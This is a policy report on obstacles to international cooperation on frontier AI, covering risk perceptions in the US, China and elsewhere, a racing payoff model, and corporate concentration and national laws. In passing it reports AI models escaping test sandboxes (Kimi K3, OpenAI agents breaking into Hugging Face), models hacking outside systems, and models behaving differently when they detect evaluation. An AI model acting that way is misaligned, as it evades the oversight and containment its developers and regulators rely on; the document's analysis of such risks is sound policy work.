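# Obstacles to international cooperation on frontier AI development

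## What cooperation on frontier AI means and what stands in its way

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Unlike software with a single function, a general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract, answer a chemistry question and operate a computer. International cooperation on frontier AI is whatever states do together to limit the dangers of these models. It ranges from modest steps, such as exchanging scientific findings, to demanding ones, such as agreeing on what nobody may build. So far states have taken a fair number of modest steps but very few demanding ones.

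Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by what models can do and sets no threshold for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Some existing rules do set thresholds for training compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that these miss the improvements developers can now make by using more compute when a model answers. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a compute threshold, which inspectors can measure, and a definition based on capabilities, which tracks the danger better.

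Very few organisations are frontier developers, meaning companies or laboratories that train frontier AI models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues, a pace that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which produced 64.5% and 24.2% of the "notable" models of 2024 identified by the research organisation Epoch AI. This count is only a rough guide to the frontier, because models can qualify through their citations or number of users as well as their power. The middle powers, states with influence and some AI capacity but no frontier developer to match the American and Chinese ones, have to deal with models they did not build.

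AI models spread easily across borders. Users anywhere can reach a closed model through its developer's online service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. Capabilities also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

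Frontier AI models can cause harm outside the country where they are built. A system built in one country can help a criminal in a second attack a hospital in a third. Applications in health care, finance and education around the world also rely on the same handful of models, so a single flaw can affect many countries at once. Strict national rules may push firms to relocate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the regulating state.

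Some AI harms can be handled without a treaty. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. According to Qiao and colleagues, the platform removed the video under its own rules after users reported it. International coordination also limits sovereignty, leaves less room for national experiments and can take years. The case for it is strongest when a state's own precautions cannot protect it, as with a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

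### Five levels of cooperation

Cooperation gets harder as each state has to give up more. States give up the least when they only share facts, as in the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities helped to write the text. Joining is easy because the report recommends no policies, so a government can nominate an expert without changing anything at home.

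Notifying other governments of incidents is harder, because a state has to admit that something went wrong and may reveal what its models can do. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a precedent for cross-border reporting on high-risk models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for notifying each other of dangerous AI events. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), make the same commitment, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Many governments would also have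 little to pass on. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Under common safety standards, states agree on the tests a model must pass or the safeguards it must have, and each state requires its own developers to meet them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a first step by the British and American AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. They agreed to build a common approach to safety testing and to run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. *Physical AI* (2026) argues for compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures rather than identical legal systems. This is a more realistic aim for states with very different courts and regulators.

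The central form of cooperation is a mutual limit on development, in which each state promises not to build certain models, or not to build them yet. The 2025 proposal for an "NPT for AI" borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Such a promise is worth little unless the parties can verify that the others comply. Limits on development differ from limits on use, which leave states free to train any model they like. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

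In joint development, states would pool money, compute and researchers to build frontier models, which would require sharing their most closely guarded secrets. No such project has produced a frontier model. The nearest precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which Ho and colleagues cite as a pattern for joint research on AI safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Close allies may find it easier to build a model together than rivals find it to exchange incident reports. The ranking by difficulty therefore applies to cooperation between rivals, and any serious limit on development has to include them.

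### Why states that want restraint may still race

Suppose two governments both think the next generation of models is dangerous, and both would rather neither built it than both did. A government that stopped while the other carried on would lose its commercial and military position, and it would still face the dangerous model, since the harm crosses borders. If neither can see what the other is doing, both carry on. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's reasonable choice, made alone, leads to an outcome they all like less than mutual restraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions in this position, which favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to others who move faster.

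How hard it is to cooperate depends on what each government wants most. If a government most wants everyone to stop, the main obstacle is its fear that others will continue, and good verification would remove much of that fear. If it most wants to continue while others stop, the agreement needs both verification and penalties or rewards large enough to make cheating unattractive.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a contest between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence, which it says would give the winner an advantage that no rival could match. It cites heavy spending (Chinese AI investment on course for $98 billion in 2025, and reported private investment of $110 billion in the United States) and American policy that shields the industry from regulation.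 This is good evidence that both countries are competing hard, but weaker evidence about how either would respond to an offer of a verifiable halt, because nobody has made one.

Two states account for most frontier AI development. This makes cooperation easier, because a useful limit needs far fewer signatories than a climate treaty does.

### The obstacles

Wilkinson and colleagues list four barriers to global AI governance: geopolitical deadlock, weakened institutions, the asymmetry between the public and private sectors, and "knowledge collapse", meaning the decline of shared ways to settle facts, along with a loss of shared values. For a negotiator, the list includes four practical obstacles: divergent views of the risk, the concentration of power in companies, weak multilateral institutions and opaque models. Great-power rivalry is a separate item on the list.

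Governments disagree about how much frontier AI matters and which of its dangers should take priority. The Chatham House paper treats this disagreement both as a reason why institutions are weak and as a symptom of knowledge collapse. Governments differ in their budgets, in how seriously they take the risks and in how willing they are to give up growth for safety. Many governments in the Global South put access to chips, data and infrastructure ahead of rules, and middle powers fear for their own access. The two leading powers also differ in public. At their Shenzhen talks in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

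**Corporate concentration.** Private companies build most frontier models, make the chips and run the data centres, so a state that signs an agreement is often making commitments that companies would have to carry out. Chatham House compares industry estimates of $527 billion in 2026 capital spending by the largest cloud companies with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Regulators mostly lack the compute and staff to examine a leading model themselves, so they depend on what developers choose to tell them. The Chatham House paper does not mention that concentration also has an advantage, since a dozen firms are easier to find and supervise than ten thousand.

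**Weakened multilateral institutions.** A multilateral institution is a standing body or process through which many states act together, such as the United Nations. Most have no power to enforce anything against a large state, and those that decide by consensus tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept. Spending cuts and American withdrawals from the World Health Organization and other bodies have weakened them further. The paper concludes that none has yet made substantial progress on AI, despite the UN's work on a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

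**Opaque models.** A frontier model consists of billions of numbers or more, adjusted in training, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Governments therefore rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from deployment. This evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves, so a reassuring result can mislead. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, does not resolve the problem because it may not reflect what drives the answer. Developers also run most of the evaluations themselves. Two governments could therefore agree on which abilities are unacceptable and still have no accepted way to establish whether a particular model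 has them.

### Rivalry as a competing explanation

Rivalry between states may explain much of what people blame on the other obstacles. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, the UN looks weak because its strongest members do not want it to be strong, and companies escape international rules because their governments see them as national champions. Inspectors would be kept from examining models because a rival would learn too much, and better science would not get them access. A government's position in the race may even shape its view of the risk, since a state that means to win has a reason to play down the danger. Reforming the UN or improving the tests would then change little.

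Relations between allies provide mixed evidence for this argument. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied successfully to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other applications rest. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken common rules even among friendly states, without great-power rivalry. The British and American institutes, however, were able to agree to test models together, which suggests that opacity is easier to work around when the parties trust each other. Rivalry does not prevent all cooperation either. The Chatham House paper, published in March 2026, described global discussions as at a standstill, but six months later the two rivals agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

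### What exists today

No binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI. States issued nonbinding declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and at Seoul and Shanghai in 2024. The United States and China have a dialogue and a planned incident channel, but their September summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Most other efforts are limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

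### What to ask of each obstacle

An obstacle can block agreement, weaken it or only delay it. If it blocks agreement, governments that want a deal will fail to reach one. The best evidence of this would be a negotiation that broke down over that obstacle while the same states settled other matters where it did not arise. If it weakens agreement, governments reach a deal with less in it, and comparing early drafts with the final text will show which clauses disappeared and who wanted them gone. If it only delays agreement, the dates will show this. Even a delay can do harm, because the best models improve from month to month while major laws take years, so a late agreement may regulate models that nobody at the frontier still builds.

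One more question applies to all four. If the obstacle had vanished and the rivalry had stayed, would the outcome have been any different?

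## Agreeing on what the danger is

Governments negotiating an agreement to limit frontier AI have to decide what to limit, and that depends on the harm they want to prevent. A government that worries about terrorists making a pathogen will ask for safeguards on who can use a model and for what. One that worries about the models themselves will ask for a ceiling on what they can do. A government that worries about a rival's lead wants no limits on its own developers, and one that fears exclusion from the technology will ask for chips and training. All of these governments can say they favour safe AI and still be unwilling to sign one another's drafts.

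### Which danger, how likely and how soon

Governments disagree about which danger matters most, how likely it is and how soon it will come. Negotiators should treat these as separate questions, because they would have to settle each one in a different way.

Loss of control means AI systems act in ways their operators cannot direct or stop. In the extreme case it is an existential risk, a threat to the survival of humanity. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as a cyberattack or a forged-video campaign. A rival's lead threatens only the states that are behind, and exclusion mainly worries states with no frontier developer of their own. Evidence can inform a ranking of these dangers but cannot settle it, because the ranking also depends on what each country values. A country may, for example, prefer suffering a cyberattack to living under a rival's dominance.

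The likelihood of catastrophe is a factual question, but experts disagree widely about it. In an interview with Zhang (张, 2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, cites a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, a figure he attributes to pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He contrasts it with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the accepted risk is far below 1%. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, reports Hinton's estimate for complete loss of control as 10% to 20%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. There are no past cases on which to base any of these estimates, so a government can choose the expert whose estimate suits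 it.

Governments that agree on everything else about the danger may still disagree about a treaty if they expect the danger at different times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A government that believes this has to act before the next round of models. A government that expects the same danger in fifteen years can race now and plan to stop later, and it will think a treaty signed today would hold it back without making it safer.

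### How governments rank the dangers

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Its signatories included the United States, China, the EU, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the host, the United Kingdom. Their positions have since diverged.

**The United States.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. He now treats a rival's lead as the main danger. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump described the feared outcomes as "things that won't happen" and explained that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Queenslander, *Trump downplays AI risks as 'things that won't happen'*,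 2026).

The next day Trump went further. In posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) places the posts in a wider argument among Trump's allies. His AI adviser David Sacks has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

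Trump's administration has nonetheless treated AI as potentially dangerous. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". His denials are about loss of control, so he could still make an agreement about dangerous users or companies.

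**China.** Chinese officials have moved towards taking loss of control seriously, but not all at the same speed. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the change through the safety frameworks issued under the country's cyberspace regulator. The September 2024 version states that a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power cannot be ruled out. The version issued a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In May 2026 the regulator told developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

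The third version came out on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), the same day as Trump's "hoax" posts. Its preface describes AI as already improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human control (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026). In two years, the framework has gone from treating the danger as a distant possibility to treating it as a present trend. But it also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

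China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, gave a different list of dangers in an essay published the day before the framework appeared. The financial site Jinrongjie summarises its six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (金融界, 2026). The first is political security, by which Chen means hostile forces using deepfakes and automated commenters to spread political rumours and stir up opposition. The second is cyberattacks, where he names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that opened a new phase, and the third is espionage and leaks. The fourth is technological monopoly, in which he includes foreign technology controls and closed models. The last two are disruption of social governance and a transformation of warfare. Chen does not list loss of control. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke takes the essay as a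 sign that Beijing worries more about people tearing society apart with AI than about rogue agents. She also reports that China dismissed that week's American warnings as "fearmongering".

Two months later, *Qiushi* published an essay much closer to those warnings. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.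 The post also cautions that the essay contains no call to slow down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The rest of the essay supports the caution. The warning about survival is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries and criticizes unnamed states that impose export controls in the name of security. To build trust, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Still, the warning was deliberate, since the journal's website repeated it eleven days later in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). The safest reading is that Chinese officials may now discuss extinction openly, which makes the subject easier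 to raise in talks, but negotiators can't tell from the warning what China would give up to prevent extinction.

**The EU and the United Kingdom.** The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The code of practice for these duties, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers loss of control alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fear of depending on American firms has grown since 2023. R. David Edelman, a former American cyber diplomat, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that this was the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference, where Europeans asked what would happen if those firms, or Washington, cut them off.

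Britain organised the 2023 summit around the extreme risks of frontier models. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more prominence to crime and national security. That month it also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The institute's work has changed less than the new name suggests. In August 2026, according to AsiaOne, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the institute was testing it, which is directly relevant to loss of control.

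India puts development first. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint", and it called the global meeting it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy also centres on development. Miailhe told Zhang that delegates from the Global South had expressed strong anxiety at a recent discussion. He said that some African countries are still building power grids and internet connections, and that many fear AI will bring a new technological dependence.

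Miailhe runs an advocacy group and was reporting what others had told him, but World Bank data cited by Qing Yuan are consistent with his account. They show that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital in the industry. China has its own reasons to stress this imbalance. Its open-weight models are popular with cost-conscious developers, and Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in emerging markets. A poorer state may well share China's complaint about exclusion without sharing its other priorities.

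### What the public thinks

Public opinion is a poor guide to these positions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, an idea their president called a hoax the same month.

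Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Yet a Chinese party journal wrote about threats to human survival. Comparing survey results across countries requires some care, because online panels in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers.

None of these questions is about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be "very concerned", and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or electricity bills. Edelman attributes much of the American discontent to data centres that people do not want in their communities. Public worry may push the US government towards regulating AI at home, but negotiators can learn little from it about which international limits voters would accept.

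### How a difference in belief can block a deal

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the estimate of danger matters so much. Suppose two governments can each race for more powerful AI or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. A race brings a chance *p* of a catastrophe, which subtracts 30 from each government's payoff no matter who caused it.

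A government that races while its rival holds back gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 30 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. This beats the 6 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 10%. Two governments with the same payoffs can therefore choose differently if they disagree about *p*. One that believes *p* is 2% expects 9.2 from racing alone, so it races, while one that believes *p* is 20% expects 2 and holds back.

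The rival's behaviour also matters. Suppose that when both race, each has an even chance of winning and the second racer does not add to the danger. The payoffs are then as follows.

| What happens | Payoff if *p* is 2% | Payoff if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 9.2 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 4.3 | −2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −0.6 | −6 |

The worried government would hold back if its rival did. But if the rival races, the worried government does better by racing too, since −2 is better than −6. One sceptical government can therefore lead a worried one to join a race it expects to end badly. This changes if each additional racer adds to the danger. If a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe, joining a rival's race is the better choice only when *p* is below 12.5%, so the worried government stays out.

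The table also shows that even the sceptic prefers mutual restraint (6) to a race between two (4.3). It can therefore sign a deal without accepting the other side's estimate, as long as it believes that if it races, its rival will too, and that cheating will be detected. A difference in belief raises the amount of verification a deal needs but does not rule the deal out.

A government will reject mutual restraint if it thinks the danger is low and is confident of winning. If it puts the probability of extinction at 2%, it will prefer a two-way race to mutual restraint when it gives itself more than about a two-thirds chance of winning. The Trump administration has taken a position close to this in public, with officials denying the danger and saying that the United States is far ahead. A negotiator facing such a government could try to weaken its confidence that the lead will last, without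 trying to change its view of the extinction risk.

### Do stated views cause policy or justify it?

Governments may choose a policy before they form a view of the risk, though the calculation assumes the reverse. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman said that the race with China looks more like "a rationalization of policy" in the United States, while in China the race is more deeply built into politics and the economy. The chair, Ryan Hass, noted that the Trump administration uses the race to explain its drive for more energy and its limits on regulation.

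The order of events favours Edelman's reading. Trump revoked Biden's order more than a year and a half before he called AI risk a hoax, so the dismissal came after the policy it supports. Basu adds motives unrelated to forecasts about AI, such as a booming stock market and a historic wave of construction. Trump's tone changed between his statements in September and November, but the most alarming event of the year came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If new evidence had driven his views, they should have shifted by September.

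The Chinese position could be a rationalisation too. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and schools rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because of shortages of chips and capital. A state that cannot win a race to the most powerful models has an interest in calling the race unwise. Chinese aims may also be changing, as jacquesthibs reports that Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about models that improve themselves, and that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

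Still, governments back some of their stated beliefs with spending or obligations, which are better evidence of what they believe than speeches. The Chinese rules for agents require developers to build in ways of stopping the agents, and China would not need such rules merely to gain a rhetorical advantage over Washington. Judged by their spending and the obligations they impose, both governments take misuse and malfunction fairly seriously, but neither has yet shown that it fears loss of control enough to slow its own developers.

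If a government states a view of the risk only to justify its policy, scientific briefings will not change that view. The remedy is to change what the government gains from racing to develop frontier AI, and its stated view should then change too.

### Cooperating for different reasons

States can agree on a rule for different reasons. Chan told Congress that a skilled attacker could spread requests across American and Chinese models so that no single company sees the whole plan. Washington would want to stop this to protect Americans, and Beijing to protect the infrastructure that Chen says is at risk. Chan suggested common safety protocols and a channel for reporting suspicious patterns of use. Miailhe would likewise begin with monitoring and responding to incidents, then widen the arrangement.

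Countries that disagree about the main danger can still agree on a measure that addresses several dangers at once. Requiring that operators be able to shut down an AI agent helps against both loss of control and hijacking by criminals. Better security around a developer's computers keeps out thieves and protects the advantage of whoever is ahead in AI.

Cooperation stops working when a measure that relieves one fear makes another worse. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would hinder misuse, but it would also deprive poorer states of the cheapest models available to them and undercut the strategy of many Chinese companies. A freeze on development would reduce the danger of losing control, but it would also lock in the current ranking of states. Export controls protect the American lead, but Chen lists technology controls among the dangers.

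Two sides can also use the same words with different aims. When American officials speak of misuse, they mostly mean weapons and hacking, whereas the first item on Chen's list includes political rumours and "harmful information". A clause against misuse would probably survive negotiation if it named attacks on power grids and the making of pathogens, but a general one would invite a dispute over censorship.

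A government's willingness to sign an agreement may also reveal very little about its view of the danger. A government that does not expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, gives up almost nothing by promising not to build it, while one that sees superintelligence as the main thing to gain from AI gives up a great deal.

### Can a common scientific report help?

Some of the disagreement may come from a lack of shared facts, which Chatham House describes as part of "knowledge collapse". But people also draw different conclusions from the same facts. American and Chinese commentators accept OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in, yet they disagree about what it means. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down. Zhong Yan took it as proof that the United States neglects safety, and in the same article criticised the EU for regulating too strictly. Trump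 went on to call the danger a hoax.

The complaint that states lack shared categories is more convincing. Qing Yuan describes flaws in widely used open-source models that hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and says that differing national rules on reporting and disclosure delayed the response. Miailhe also says that states have no common way to classify AI risks or recognise an incident. Governments that count different things as incidents will produce different statistics, and each will take its own statistics as confirming its view of the danger.

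The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is the most serious attempt to build agreement on what the danger is. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 independent experts contribute, and the advisory panel comments on the drafts. The 2026 edition sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, which gives negotiators a vocabulary that isn't tied to any one government. The report says existing models show early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible, and that experts differ widely on how likely it is.

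That is an honest summary, but a government cannot use it to determine whether *p* is 2% or 20%. It also dates quickly. The report came out in February, five months before the break-in. The report doesn't settle which danger should come first, either.

The United States nominated a panel member for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but not for the 2026 edition. The evidence of danger had not weakened in between, but the US administration had changed. A scientific report can narrow a disagreement between governments that want to know the answer, but governments that do not are harder to influence, and the UN's new scientific panel will face the same difficulty.

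### Signs that perceptions are the obstacle

When talks stall, delegates often say that the two sides see the risk differently. They may be right, or they may be avoiding saying that they distrust each other. One way to find out is to offer the reluctant government a limit it can verify, together with something else it wants. If it accepts, the obstacle was distrust or wanting more in return. If it still refuses, it probably does not believe in the danger, or it expects to win the race to develop AI.

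The drafting record also helps show whether states disagree about the danger or distrust each other. When they disagree about the danger, delegations accept a mechanism but argue over what should trigger it. For example, they agree to notify each other of incidents but cannot agree whether a model that escapes from a test counts as one. When the problem is distrust, they can define an incident easily enough but argue over who may inspect the computers.

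A country's position also depends on who negotiates for it. China's cyberspace regulator and its security ministry published quite different lists of dangers within two days of each other, so sending a different delegation could change the Chinese position even if the rivalry stayed the same. If a country's position shifts after a joint test or a technical briefing while the balance of power stays the same, that is the clearest sign that the obstacle was how it perceived the danger.

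## Binding the companies that build the models

Governments that agree on a danger from frontier AI still need companies to act on it. Negotiators therefore need to know whether the other government can make its developers comply, and how much those developers have already influenced what it is willing to offer.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Companies built nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them.

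Most of this hardware is privately owned. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the source of the national percentages, reports that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the American lead is too large for that to matter much.

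Rising costs will make it harder for anyone else to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the most expensive chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

Public budgets are tiny by comparison. The estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 works out at about $60 million an hour. When Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, roughly $125 million at the time, which the companies would spend in about two hours. By February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, or $74 million an hour. The institute now gives its funding as £66 million a year, which those four companies would spend in a little over an hour, about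 the same ratio as before.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than training it, and much of the capital spending goes on data centres that serve ordinary customers. An AI institute needs enough compute to run its own tests, salaries that can attract people who might otherwise join a developer, and access to the models. More money would pay for the first two, but access depends on the companies' consent or on a law.

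### How concentration gets in the way

Before it negotiates limits on dangerous models, a government has to say which models are dangerous, and most of the people who know work for the companies that build them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed American framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even a model's ability to help make weapons. The framework would leave the American AI institute to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. It also attaches legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. If one country can't define its terms without the companies' help, two rival countries will find it even harder, because each will suspect the other's companies of writing the definition.

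Governments also rely on what developers choose to tell them, because regulators cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data, model designs or safety results, which companies regard as proprietary, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. Under a treaty, a state would base its assurances of compliance on what its developers had told it. If a developer left something out, the state would mislead its partners without knowing it.

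Developers sometimes leave safety concerns out of their public statements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A government relying on the company's public statements could easily have missed those warnings.

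Companies also lobby over what the rules contain. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million, according to figures cited by Wilkinson and colleagues. That total covers the whole industry and every subject it lobbies on, so it is weak evidence about frontier AI. Changes to the text of Trump's June 2026 executive order are better evidence. A leaked draft gave the government 90 days to review the most powerful models before release, but the signed version gave it 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says that Trump put off signing the stricter draft after pushback from industry, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks.

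That is one consultant's account, but the sequence of drafts fits it. Even the 30 days turned out to be optional. In August, the White House went over the arrangement with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes it as letting companies submit models for testing without requiring them to.

Governments protect their developers because they see them as national assets. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race for global dominance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the administration at the time saw a hands-off policy towards companies as the best way to win. A foreign government that wants to restrain an American developer therefore has to deal with the US government as well as the company.

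These difficulties have different remedies. A government can make up for its lack of knowledge by hiring experts and passing disclosure laws, and it can resist lobbyists if it wants to. But a government that shields a company to win a race would probably shield a state laboratory just as firmly.

### How far national law reaches

A treaty binds the states that sign it. It constrains a company only when a state writes its treaty commitments into domestic law, gives an authority the power to enforce that law, and the authority uses that power. Several jurisdictions now have laws that a treaty could build on. The details of the two U.S. state laws below come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

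| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
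| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public in China | Control content; for services that could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and register | Warnings and suspension of the service |

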